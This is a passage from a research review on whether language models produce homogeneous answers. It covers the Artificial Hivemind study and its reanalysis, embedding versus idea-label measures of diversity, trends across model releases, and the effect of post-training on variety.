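One of the experiments showed no clear drop in diversity. Meincke and his co-authors suggest the task was so constrained that it allowed little variety to begin with. A comparison on a narrow task can therefore miss convergence that would be obvious on an open one.

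### AI-written answers in the human sample

All these comparisons depend on people answering for themselves. Most use online workers, who are paid for finishing and can easily paste the prompt into a chatbot. If some of their answers come from a model, the human set will include more of the model's ideas, and the measured gap between people and models will be too small.

How much too small depends on the measure. Suppose a share c of the participants submit a chatbot's list. The average pairwise distance in the human sample becomes

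d = (1 − c)² H + 2c(1 − c) X + c² M

where H is the distance between two people's own lists, M is the distance between two models' lists, and X is the distance between a person's list and a model's. With Wenger and Kenett's values for the Alternate Uses Task (H = 0.738 and M = 0.459) and an invented 0.70 for X, a sample in which a fifth of the participants cheat has a distance of 0.715. That hides less than a tenth of the gap of 0.279, because only 4% of the pairs consist of two chatbot lists. Average distance is therefore fairly robust to cheating, but for the same reason it is a poor way to detect it. A count of the most common idea would suffer more, since the cheats would tend to submit the same one.

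Researchers use different methods to check whether participants used chatbots. Deng and colleagues measured the time people spent away from the survey, which catches someone who switches to a chatbot on the same computer but not someone who uses a phone. Wenger and Kenett removed very fast participants, then compared the rest with people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots became common. The earlier participants' lists were more varied on the Alternate Uses Task, as one would expect if chatbots had contaminated the newer sample, but less varied on the other two tests, so the comparison gives no consistent sign of contamination. The older data are also public, so models may have learned from them, which could make the models' answers resemble those of the earlier participants.

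Screening cannot remove the gradual influence of reading AI-written text, which can shape ideas people regard as their own. This influence could make their ideas more or less diverse. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 volunteers to suggest a use for an object after reading a few examples. The examples were earlier participants' answers, mixed in some conditions with a few or many of ChatGPT's ideas, and each new answer became an example for later participants in the same condition. People who saw many of ChatGPT's ideas produced more diverse sets of ideas than people who saw none, measured by the median distance between embeddings, but their individual ideas were no more creative.

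This seems to contradict the brainstorming result, but the tasks differ. These volunteers read a few ideas and then had to write their own, while Lee and Chung's participants could submit what ChatGPT gave them. People in the condition without AI saw only one another's ideas, so the AI examples may have kept the other volunteers from repeating the same few ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured diversity with embeddings alone, so some of the increase could be a change in wording. A human sample collected today may therefore be more or less varied than one from 2020. Only answers that predate chatbots avoid this problem, and researchers collected those for only a few tasks and objects.

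## Many models, one prompt: the Artificial Hivemind study and its reanalysis

Jiang and colleagues asked models for things people commonly want from chatbots, such as slogans, jokes, birthday messages and short explanations, rather than uses for a brick. They compared far more models than Wenger and Kenett did, and their study won a best paper award in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the study using some of the original answers and thousands of new ones. They concluded that the published evidence does not establish that models form an "Artificial Hivemind".

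### Requests with many possible answers

The prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English requests from it and used GPT-4o to select those that could have several equally good answers. The 26,070 selected requests make up the Infinity-Chat dataset. Of these, 58% ask for creative content, such as a joke about electric vehicles, and 15% ask for help with brainstorming.

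The main tests used 100 of these prompts. To check that they were open-ended, the researchers asked 86 people online to judge them. Each prompt had three judges, and a majority of its three judges called the prompt open-ended in 89 of the 100 cases. The judges also estimated how many reasonable answers each prompt allowed. The estimate was more than 20 in 35% of cases and fewer than three in 19%. Even models with nothing in common would often give the same idea in reply to a prompt with fewer than three reasonable answers.

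Answers to the more open prompts were only slightly more varied by cosine similarity. A model's answers had an average similarity of 0.800 on prompts where at least one judge saw room for more than 20 answers, compared with 0.837 on the other prompts. The scores alone don't show whether the models made little use of the extra room or cosine similarity misses most of the added variety.

### Within one model and between models

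More than 70 models answered every prompt 50 times each, and the main results cover 25 of the models. The researchers set the temperature to 1 and top-p to 0.9, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability. They then embedded the answers and measured how often the similarity between answers exceeded 0.7 or 0.8.

These settings produced the within-model repetition described earlier, with average similarities above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which drops any token much less likely than the most likely one. They report that 81% of pairs still had similarities above 0.7, and 61.2% above 0.8. They concluded that better sampling would not be enough and that developers need to change how they train models.

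Rewording the prompts made little difference either. The researchers had a model paraphrase 30 prompts four times each and collected answers from 42 models. Answers to the same wording had an average similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for answers to different wordings of the same prompt.

The Artificial Hivemind study offers several kinds of evidence that different models give similar answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different developers used the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. Two Qwen models returned the same motto word for word. The researchers also pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt from the 25 models and selected the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all come from one model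 if every model had its own distinct ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the last figure, eight models, needs a second reference point: the number expected if it made no difference which model had written an answer. In that case, each model would have about a 0.125 chance of having no answer among 50 drawn at random, so the expected number of models is 25 × 0.875 = 21.9. Eight is closer to one than to 22. The 50 most similar answers are not a random draw, so 21.9 is only a rough guide, but it makes eight look like weaker evidence that all the models answer alike. Identical answers are also hard to interpret, since people asked to complete "as busy as a" would often give the same word.

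### A stricter baseline

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of randomly paired answers, which mostly respond to different prompts and so share no topic. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with answers that Jiang's team shared from 43 of the original models, and found a median similarity of about 0.11.

A fairer baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. For 50 prompts, the researchers clustered the answers' embeddings and paired answers from different clusters. For 15 prompts, they had the language model Claude Fable 5 label each of 100 answers per prompt with a single core idea, then paired answers with different ideas. The second method is a more independent check because it doesn't use embeddings to decide which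 answers differ.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | under 1% | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, any ideas (original study, min-p) | not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

Two different ideas that answer the same prompt therefore typically have a similarity of 0.7, and a fifth to a third of such pairs score above 0.8. This baseline varies so much between prompts that no single threshold can work for all of them. Under the clustering method, the typical similarity of different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one prompt to 0.90 for another, and it was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 prompts.

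The original pairs still pass 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas (61.2% against 32% or 20%), so some convergence remains. Its size can be roughly estimated. Suppose that every pair with the same idea passes 0.8, and that pairs with different ideas pass at the 32% rate. If s is the share of pairs with the same idea, then

s + (1 − s) × 0.32 = 0.612

which gives s = 0.43. With the 20% rate, s is 0.52. If some same-idea pairs fall below 0.8, as they surely do, s must be higher. So two answers from one model would share an idea about half the time or more, as they would if one idea had a 70% share.

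That estimate and the ratio of two to three share a weakness. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% as a share of response pairs, but the chart it comes from appears to sort prompts by the average similarity of their answers. The two shares can differ. If every prompt had an average similarity of 0.82 and its individual pairs were normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 0.1, all the averages would exceed 0.8 but only 58% of the pairs would. The remaining effect may therefore be smaller than the ratio suggests.

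The baseline may also be biased in the other direction. The different-idea pairs all come from models, so a shared style that makes different ideas look alike would raise the baseline. Answers to different prompts were about as similar when they came from one model as when they came from two (0.111 against 0.109), so a model's individual style adds almost nothing when the topics differ. Testing whether style matters within a topic would require human answers.

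### What the models compare time to

The best-known example in the original study is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 1,250 answers in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

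Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, and collected 50 answers per model and topic. Two-dimensional plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new answers and 18% to 19% in the original study's answers, so a plot can hide most of the structure. Three clustering programs each found more than two clusters for every topic in the new answers.

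This evidence is weaker than it sounds. One program found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, and another found 6 to 17. The second program found only two or three clusters in samples of the original answers that were the same size as the new set. The number of clusters depends on the program's settings, and a cluster of embeddings does not necessarily correspond to an idea.

The labels are more informative because they record what each answer says. The procedure for the new answers about time was as follows:

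1. The researchers labelled 15 answers by hand as examples.
2. Claude Fable 5 read the other 735 in batches and recorded everything that each answer compared time to. It could add labels as it went but could not merge or rename them.
3. Afterwards it merged labels for the same thing, such as "scroll" and "book", and a separate session of the model reviewed each merger. This reduced 42 labels to 37.
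4. Another session labelled 100 of the answers without seeing the list. Its main label was among the first reader's labels every time.

The same model did nearly all the labelling and checking, so separate sessions could make the same mistake. But a reader can easily see whether a metaphor mentions a river. The doubtful cases involve questions such as whether an ocean or a tide should count as a separate idea. The original answers went through a similar procedure, and the blind check agreed on 96 of 100.

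| Time compared to | New answers (750) | New answers with one metaphor (617) | Original answers (2,150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Effective number of metaphors | 6.23 | 1.86 | 7.11 |

The shares in the first and third columns overlap because some answers offer several metaphors. In the new set, 132 answers were menus of options for the user to choose from. Only five of the 15 models wrote menus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 86% of its answers.

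These menus explain why the effective number of metaphors is 6.23 in one column and 1.86 in the next. The first figure counts all 1,229 metaphors in the answers, so an answer that lists five has five times the weight of an answer that gives one. The river appears in 80.5% of the answers but makes up only 49% of the metaphors. Among the 617 answers that give only one metaphor, the river's share is 85.1% and the effective number is 1.86. In the original set, one model that answered with brainstorming lists supplied 37% of the metaphors, and without it the effective number falls from 7.11 to 2.05.

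The effective number here is near two because one metaphor is very common and several are rare. Two equally common metaphors could also give that number, as the original description suggests, but the weaver ranked below second in both sets.

### One metaphor or two

On this prompt, the two teams disagree more about how to describe the answers than about how concentrated they are. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not dispute the concentration, and their labels are better evidence of it than the original plot. The labels also show convergence across models without using embeddings. Only 210 of the 2,150 original answers lack a river. A model that left it out of more than half of its 50 answers would account for at least 26 of those 210, so at most eight models can have done so, and at least 35 of the 43 compared time to a river in at least half of their answers.

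The description still affects the choice of remedy. If models could produce only two metaphors, adding a third would require changing the models. If the alternatives already appear occasionally, a better prompt may make them more frequent. But the pooled counts make the rare metaphors look more common than they are, because 26 of the 37 in the new set appear only in menus, and a user who gets a single metaphor will usually get the river.

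Here too, the measured diversity depends on how finely one sorts the metaphors. The labels also record what each answer uses its metaphor to say about time, for example that no moment can be kept. The new river metaphors make 49 such points, with an effective number of about 15. The answers are therefore repetitive in their imagery but more varied in what they say about time.

Time is also an unusually favourable example, since only "change" had more concentrated answers. In samples of 100 answers per topic, the most common idea accounted for 68% of answers about time but 23% of answers about nature. The effective number of ideas was 1.63 for time and 4.90 for nature.

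Nobody knows how many people would also choose a river. The image goes back at least to Heraclitus, so a model that favours it may be reproducing a human habit. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) notes that Infinity-Chat contains human ratings of the models' answers but no answers written by people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but discarded the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

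Jiang and colleagues had already acknowledged that their analysis might oversimplify creative expression and that embedding similarity might miss some variation.

### Rewording the request

The reanalysis also challenges the conclusion that developers must change training. One sampling method's failure says nothing about other remedies that work without retraining, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody had shown min-p sampling to increase diversity in the first place. They tested prompts instead. The plain request was "Write a metaphor about" a topic, and the five alternatives were:

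- a request for a creative metaphor
- a request for an original, memorable one that avoids clichés
- a request to draw on an unexpected domain
- a persona, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery
- an instruction to consider what most language models would write and then do something else

The researchers used the same 12 topics and 15 models, and measured the spread of the embeddings in three ways: average pairwise distance, effective rank and the participation ratio. The last two estimate how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. When the researchers pooled the models' answers, all three measures rose for every alternative prompt, and the poet persona had the largest effect. Longer answers can't explain the poet's result, since its metaphors were about 26% shorter than the plain ones.

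To see whether the extra spread reflected new ideas, Claude Fable 5 assigned a core idea to each of 100 answers per topic, for the plain prompt and two of the alternatives. The averages for the poet persona were:

| Measure | Plain prompt | Poet persona |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 13.8 | 44.8 |
| Effective rank | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Share of the most common idea | 48% | 34% |
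| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

The participation ratio more than tripled, while the effective number of ideas rose by about a fifth, which was not statistically significant. The instruction to avoid what other models would write had much the same result, with an effective number of 3.97. The prompts did reduce repetition, as the share of the most common idea fell clearly.

But the count may have missed some new ideas. The researchers kept an idea only if at least 10 of the 100 answers expressed it, and left the other answers unclassified. The unclassified share rose from 20% with the plain prompt to 39–45% with the alternative prompts. If 60 answers were divided equally among four ideas and the other 40 each expressed a different one, the researchers' method would give an effective number of 4, while counting every idea would give 19.7. If the 40 were just odd versions of the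 four common ideas, 4 would be about right. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish these cases with their method, so the experiment doesn't show that the prompts failed to add ideas.

The alternative prompts made each model's answers more varied but did not clearly make the models less similar to one another. The researchers averaged each model's embeddings for a topic and compared the 15 averages. The pairwise distance between these averages fell by 3% to 12% for four of the five alternative prompts and rose by 4% for the prompt that asked for an unexpected domain. Effective rank and the participation ratio rose modestly in this comparison.

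With the plain prompt, the average similarity within one model's answers was 0.805, close to the original study's figure. The pooled figures imply an average of about 0.65 between the answers of different models. The original study's range was higher, at 0.71 to 0.82, but the two studies used different prompts and models.

### What the results mean for embedding measures

The rewording experiment shows that embedding spread can rise a great deal without a matching rise in the number of common ideas. Embedding measures can also contradict one another. Within single models, time was the least diverse of the 12 topics by average pairwise distance, but the second most diverse by effective rank and the most diverse by participation ratio. The answers were packed tightly around the river, but the small differences among them pointed in many directions. Average distance is the better guide to concentration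 here because time also ranked near the bottom by idea labels.

Cosine similarity is an imprecise way to judge whether a single pair of answers shares an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues tested it using the labels as the correct answer. A randomly chosen same-idea pair had a higher similarity than a randomly chosen different-idea pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score of 0.8 is therefore some evidence of a shared idea, but not much.

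An average can also hide how the answers are distributed. A set with one dominant metaphor and a few very different ones can have the same average similarity as a set of mild variations on a single theme, but only the first offers a persistent user something new. Reporting the share of the most common idea together with the effective number would distinguish these cases.

### What a tested measure would need

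Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that no measure of shared ideas has passed a proper test on the kind of prompts and the number of answers that researchers now use. They find problems with each of the obvious replacements for cosine similarity. Counts of shared words reflect wording rather than ideas. Language model judges tend to prefer text like their own, and their ratings shift with the wording of the instructions. People can't read millions of answers. The researchers think the objection to judges applies less to their own idea labels, because a label names something a reader can check in the text, unlike a similarity rating.

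They propose the following test:

1. Collect many answers to each of a set of real, open-ended user requests.
2. Have people judge how similar the answers are.
3. Compare the candidate measures with these judgments. The candidates would include cosine similarity at several thresholds, ratings by language models, word-based scores and the effective number of categories that human annotators assign.
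4. Set any threshold by the human judgments instead of by convention.

Tevet and Berant ran a similar test with older models and found that embeddings were the best automatic measure of content, though people still did better. A new test would need current embedding models and longer lists of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also call for human answers to the same prompts and a proper baseline for how many models appear among the most similar answers.

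Human judgments of similarity are needed in practice because other researchers have adopted the original method. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), for example, uses the same 100 prompts, embedding model and average cosine similarity. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* has begun to collect these judgments. In one of its examples, two answers to a request for a linear graph have an embedding similarity of 0.852, well above the 0.8 threshold. The answers define such a graph in incompatible ways, and three people rated their overall similarity at 3, 1 and 2 out of 5.

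## Change across model releases

Jiang and colleagues, like Wenger and Kenett, compared models available at about the same time, so their results can't show whether newer models resemble one another more than older ones did. Two studies from 2026 compared releases from several years, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Patel, Crossman and colleagues found in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* that models from different developers have become more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, by Ziliang Qiu and colleagues, reports that each model's outputs have become more similar to one another and, on many measures, less similar to those of other models.

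### Three years of embeddings

Patel and colleagues collected answers from 68 models by 12 developers. The oldest came out in March 2023 and the newest in July 2026. Each model answered every prompt once. The prompts were ten objects from the AUT and the 100 everyday requests from Infinity-Chat that Jiang and colleagues had used. The analysis had four steps:

1. An embedding model converted each answer to a vector. For the AUT, a model's whole list of uses for an object became one vector.
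2. The researchers listed the 27 months in which any of the models had come out and grouped them, in order, into nine periods of three release months each. The early periods cover more calendar time because releases were rarer.
3. Within each period, they computed the cosine distance between the answers of every two models from different developers and averaged it over the prompts.
4. They fitted a straight line to the distances across the nine periods. They did this 1,000 times, each time drawing one model per developer and period, so that developers with many models would not dominate.

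All 1,000 lines sloped downward for both sets of prompts. On the AUT, the distance fell by 0.01385 per period, from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Infinity-Chat, it fell by 0.00167 per period, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Over the eight steps from the first period to the last, these slopes imply total declines of 0.111 and 0.013, or about 22% and 4% of the starting distances.

The Infinity-Chat change is very small. In Jiang and colleagues' data, rewording a prompt changed the average similarity by 0.04, three times as much, though they used a different embedding model. The 1,000 lines are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all use the same answers. If a developer has only one model in a period, every draw picks that model. This happens most in the early periods, which had the most influence on the slopes. The AUT result depends on only ten objects.

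Patel and colleagues suggest that models are becoming less creative, but their measure compares models with one another and doesn't score their answers. In early 2025, Haase and colleagues scored the answers of 14 models and found no rise in creativity over the previous 18 to 24 months.

### Ninety pairs, rated for meaning and form

Qiu and colleagues doubted that a single embedding score captures what people mean by similar answers. They assembled 25 measures in five groups:

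- content: whole-answer embeddings, sentence matching, and two measures of word overlap, BLEU and ROUGE-L
- vocabulary: its variety and how common the words are
- grammar: for example, the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech
- structure: length, paragraphs, headers and lists
- style and presentation: for example, readability, emotional tone, punctuation, bold type, and stock openings and closings such as "Great question!" or "Let me know if you need more"

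Sentence matching matches each sentence in one answer with the most similar sentence in the other and averages the similarities. It repeats this in the other direction and combines the two averages, P and R, as 2PR/(P + R). BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed.

To see which measures agree with people, the researchers ran a rating study:

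1. They drew 90 pairs of answers from a pool of 500 in Infinity-Chat. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt. The pairs came from all four quarters of the range of embedding similarity, without the top and bottom 5%.
2. They edited some of the answers to add variety in headers, bullet points, openings and closings, and tried to keep the content the same.
3. Eight people rated how similar the answers were overall, from 1 to 5, with three people for each pair.
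4. A day later, the same people rated the same pairs separately for meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they are written).

People agreed more about form than about meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.606 for form and 0.329 for meaning. Individuals were consistent, however. When they saw a pair again, they gave the same meaning score in 19 of 24 cases and were never more than one point off.

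Overall ratings depended mainly on meaning (a correlation of 0.714 with form held constant) and less on form (0.326 with meaning held constant). The rank correlations between the four content measures and people's average ratings were:

| Measure | Rated meaning | 95% interval | Rated form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence matching | 0.606 | 0.462 to 0.722 | 0.263 |
| BLEU | 0.538 | 0.358 to 0.688 | 0.325 |
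| ROUGE-L | 0.525 | 0.345 to 0.670 | 0.260 |
| Whole-answer embeddings | 0.417 | 0.220 to 0.586 | 0.140 |

The best match for rated form was whether both answers used a list (0.590).

### When shared words are a sign of shared ideas

These results are mixed for word-based measures. Shuffled words counted as more diverse than sensible sentences under Self-BLEU, and counting distinct n-grams often failed to separate five different answers from five paraphrases of one. But in the rating study, BLEU and ROUGE-L matched people's judgments of meaning at least as well as embeddings did.

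Much of the difference probably comes from the texts each study used. Tevet and Berant asked workers to express one idea in five different forms, which is the hardest case for a measure that counts shared words. Qiu and colleagues used answers that models had written to the same prompt, and models that share an idea often share phrases too. The editing changed layout and stock phrases but left the main wording alone, so it did not create paraphrases. A word-overlap score could therefore work well on these pairs but fail on text written by people, who vary their phrasing more.

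The editing may also have put embeddings at a slight disadvantage. Qiu and colleagues removed formatting marks before they calculated BLEU and ROUGE-L, but left them in when they embedded the answers. The effect was probably small, since embedding similarity was almost unrelated to whether both answers used headers (−0.020) or lists (0.139) in the pool of 500 pairs. The rating scale may matter more. A score of 1 meant that two answers were as different as answers to that question could be, so people adjusted for the prompt. Cosine similarity does not adjust for the prompt, so answers to the same prompt tend to score high even when their ideas differ, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed.

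The sample is too small to rank the four measures with confidence. Their intervals overlap widely, and the 90 pairs come from at most 50 prompts, so they are not all independent. The ratings of meaning also contain a lot of error. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.60 for the average of three, and even a perfect measure would correlate with that average at only about 0.77 (√0.60). Against that ceiling, 0.606 for sentence matching is quite good, and 0.417 for embeddings is a little over half.

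### Similar things in different words

The next step was to compare 18 current and recent models. Each answered 279 Infinity-Chat prompts, with at least 30 usable answers per model and prompt. The researchers had removed requests for a particular style or format from the prompts. For every measure they calculated three average distances: between two answers by the same model to the same prompt (D_intra), between answers by two different models to the same prompt (D_inter), and between random pairs drawn from all prompts and models (D_random). Normalised similarity combines them:

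N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

N is 1 if two models' answers are as close as two answers by one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. For embeddings:

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.905

For BLEU:

N = (0.992 − 0.939) / (0.992 − 0.837) = 0.053 / 0.155 ≈ 0.341

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
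| Whole-answer embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The bottom row shows how distinctive some habits are. A given model either usually ends its answers with a stock offer of help or usually doesn't, so two of its answers differ in this respect only 10% of the time. Answers from two different models differ 30% of the time, almost as often as random pairs.

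The 0.905 reference is lenient because random pairs mostly answer different prompts, and Schaeffer and colleagues criticised this kind of baseline. If the reference were instead the typical distance they found between different ideas for the same prompt, about 0.30, N for embeddings would be (0.300 − 0.176)/(0.300 − 0.101) = 0.62. The 0.30 comes from another embedding model, so 0.62 only illustrates how strongly N depends on the reference. Qiu and colleagues use N only to rank measures.

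The 0.341 figure has a different problem. Concluding from it that models use different words for the same content assumes that BLEU measures only wording, but BLEU correlated at 0.538 with rated meaning. Some of the low overlap between models may therefore come from different content. Sentence matching is the better evidence that models share content, since it was closest to people's ratings of meaning and still gave an N of 0.805.

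### What changed from 2024 to 2026

To study change over time, Qiu and colleagues used 15 of the 18 models. These are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and they include one model per year from each of five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite).

Models became more repetitive across releases. The distance between answers by the same model changed significantly on 22 of the 25 measures and fell on 17 of those. The distance between different models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14 of those. On some measures, the two distances moved in opposite directions. For word commonness, for example, the distance within a model fell from 0.097 to 0.080, while the distance between models rose from 0.138 to 0.183.

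| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole-answer embeddings | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching | +9.6% |
| ROUGE-L | +3.2% |
| BLEU | +1.2% |
| Whether answers use lists | −39.8% |
| Answer length | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock closing | +169.0% |

The count of 14 out of 21 gives little information about ideas, because only four of the 25 measures concern content and the largest increases are in vocabulary and stock phrases. The main evidence for divergence in ideas is the 9.6% rise in sentence matching.

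Part of that rise could come from length. Suppose one answer has 4 sentences, and another makes the same 4 points in 4 sentences and adds 8 more. Every sentence in the short answer has a perfect match, so P is 1. In the long answer, 4 sentences have a similarity of 1 and the other 8 have a similarity of, say, 0.4 with their nearest match, so R is 0.6. The score is 2 × 1 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75, a distance of 0.25. Without the 8 extra sentences, the distance would be 0. Differences in length between models grew by 31.5%, so the rise may reflect extra detail as well as different ideas.

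The significance tests also have a limited scope. Qiu and colleagues estimated uncertainty by resampling the prompts, which shows that the changes would probably hold for other prompts of the same kind, but not that they would hold for another five model families. Each year has only five models, which make ten pairs, so a change in one family's outputs affects four of the ten.

### How both studies can be right

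Both studies measured the embedding distance between models and found that it fell. The apparent conflict comes from the other measures, which Patel and colleagues did not use.

Whole-answer embeddings and sentence matching can show different trends across model releases because an embedding of a long answer mostly reflects its topic and general approach. One of the prompts asks for Teacher's Day gift ideas. Suppose two older models both suggest a mug and a box of chocolates, one in a chatty paragraph and the other in a formal letter. Two newer models both recommend inexpensive, personal gifts sorted by budget, but one lists a plant and a framed class photo and the other a notebook and a handwritten card. The newer answers could easily have closer embeddings, even though only the older ones suggest the same gifts.

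Repetition within each model can also lower the distance between models. If every embedding has length 1, two answers by the same model have an expected similarity of r², where r is the length of that model's average embedding. For two models the expected similarity is

r₁ × r₂ × cos φ

where φ is the angle between their average embeddings. Suppose that each model's own answers have a similarity of 0.80 and that cos φ is 0.90. The similarity between the models is then 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, a distance of 0.28. If each model's own answers become more alike, with a similarity of 0.90, the distance between the models falls to 0.19, although their average answers are at exactly the same angle as before. Patel and colleagues had one answer per model and prompt, so they couldn't separate this effect from a real convergence between models. The same reasoning strengthens the results of Qiu and colleagues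 where distances between models rose, because greater repetition within models would normally pull those distances down.

The AUT result is the strongest evidence that ideas themselves have converged, because the distance fell by about a fifth even though a list of uses has little room for an introduction or a difference in approach. But newer models might partly be listing their uses in a more uniform style. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the gap between models and people halved, and Patel and colleagues did not run a similar check.

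### Convergence during training

Qiu and colleagues also compared copies of two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, that the developers had published after each stage of post-training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The second is direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. The third is reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

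The embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after the first stage to 0.172 after the second and 0.164 after the third. Their answers also became more similar as measured by sentence matching, BLEU and ROUGE-L. By the last stage, the models differed less in how many list items they wrote, but more in their use of headers and stock openings and closings.

All four content measures therefore moved in the same direction during training but not across releases. If newer models differed from older ones only in having more of this kind of post-training, sentence matching should have shown convergence too. Something else must have moved that measure in the opposite direction, perhaps the growing differences in length. This inference is tentative because the comparison involves only one pair of models.

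### Trends across models of different sizes

A trend across releases can also come from a change in which models the sample includes. Zhang and colleagues found that small models often give more varied answers than large ones from the same family. Suppose small models average 5 different answers out of 10, and large ones average 3. A sample with three small models and one large one averages 4.5, and a later sample with one small model and three large ones averages 3.5. Diversity seems to have fallen by one answer, although neither kind of model has changed.

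Patel and colleagues balanced their sample by developer but not by size, and they list model size among the remaining checks. Qiu and colleagues chose the closest sizes available, but their Qwen models still went from 14 billion parameters in 2024 and 2025 to 9 billion in 2026. Their 2026 OLMo model also has a new architecture, so they call their trends descriptive. They avoided large commercial models because collecting 30 answers per prompt would have cost too much, so the results may not apply to the models most people use.

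Controlling for model size can make a trend across releases much weaker. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", with eight runs each. The answers were single words, so they could be compared by exact match, without embeddings. Each model received a score in bits, which is higher when its answers are rarer among the other models. Across six major developers' models, scores fell with release order (a correlation of −0.27), so newer models tended to give more conventional answers. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and was no longer significant. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models still gave more conventional answers, while several of the newest Claude models gave less conventional ones.

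The same data suggest that reasoning is a further confound. Of 25 models that can reason in writing before answering or answer directly, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning than without it. Qiu and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could, to keep the years comparable. None of their 2024 models had a reasoning option, but several later ones did. If the effect also holds for longer answers, their method understates how alike the newer models are in ordinary use.

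Comparing models of similar size can even show diversity rising. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 different requests for each topic. A language model split the answers into 70 million factual claims, and a program grouped claims with the same meaning. They measured diversity as the effective number of claims, which uses the same formula as the effective number of ideas. This number rose over three years of releases for most sizes and families, with Qwen as the exception, although larger models scored lower than smaller ones. Every model still covered fewer claims than a set of web pages from a Google search.

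Wright and colleagues measured variety across many different requests, while Qiu and colleagues repeated the same request. A newer model may cover more facts about a topic across 200 different requests and still give nearly the same answer each time someone repeats one of them.

Even models of the same family and size differ in several ways, because each release usually brings new data and new training methods. Parikh's study includes an unusually clean comparison between two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and the later V3.2, which were built from the same pretrained model. V3.2 scored 3.23 bits and V3-0324 scored 1.61, so V3.2's answers were far less conventional, and the difference must come from the training after pretraining.

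## What training does to diversity, and what diversity predicts

Most studies find that post-training reduces variety, although it increased variety in the two DeepSeek models. Some of the lost answers are wrong or unusable, and the measured loss depends heavily on whether researchers count them.

### Diversity among outputs that work

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured diversity only among outputs that pass a quality bar. They wrote 108 programming tasks that describe an input, such as rows of four numbers, and leave the model to decide what to compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error, and two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same results on all the inputs. Renaming the variables in a program therefore can't make it count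 as a new idea. The simplest version of their score is

effective semantic diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs written

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs. Eight of them run, and all eight are different, so the model scores 8/32 = 0.25. If a trained model also writes 32 programs, and 28 run but only 14 of those are different, it scores 14/32 = 0.44, although half of its working programs are duplicates.

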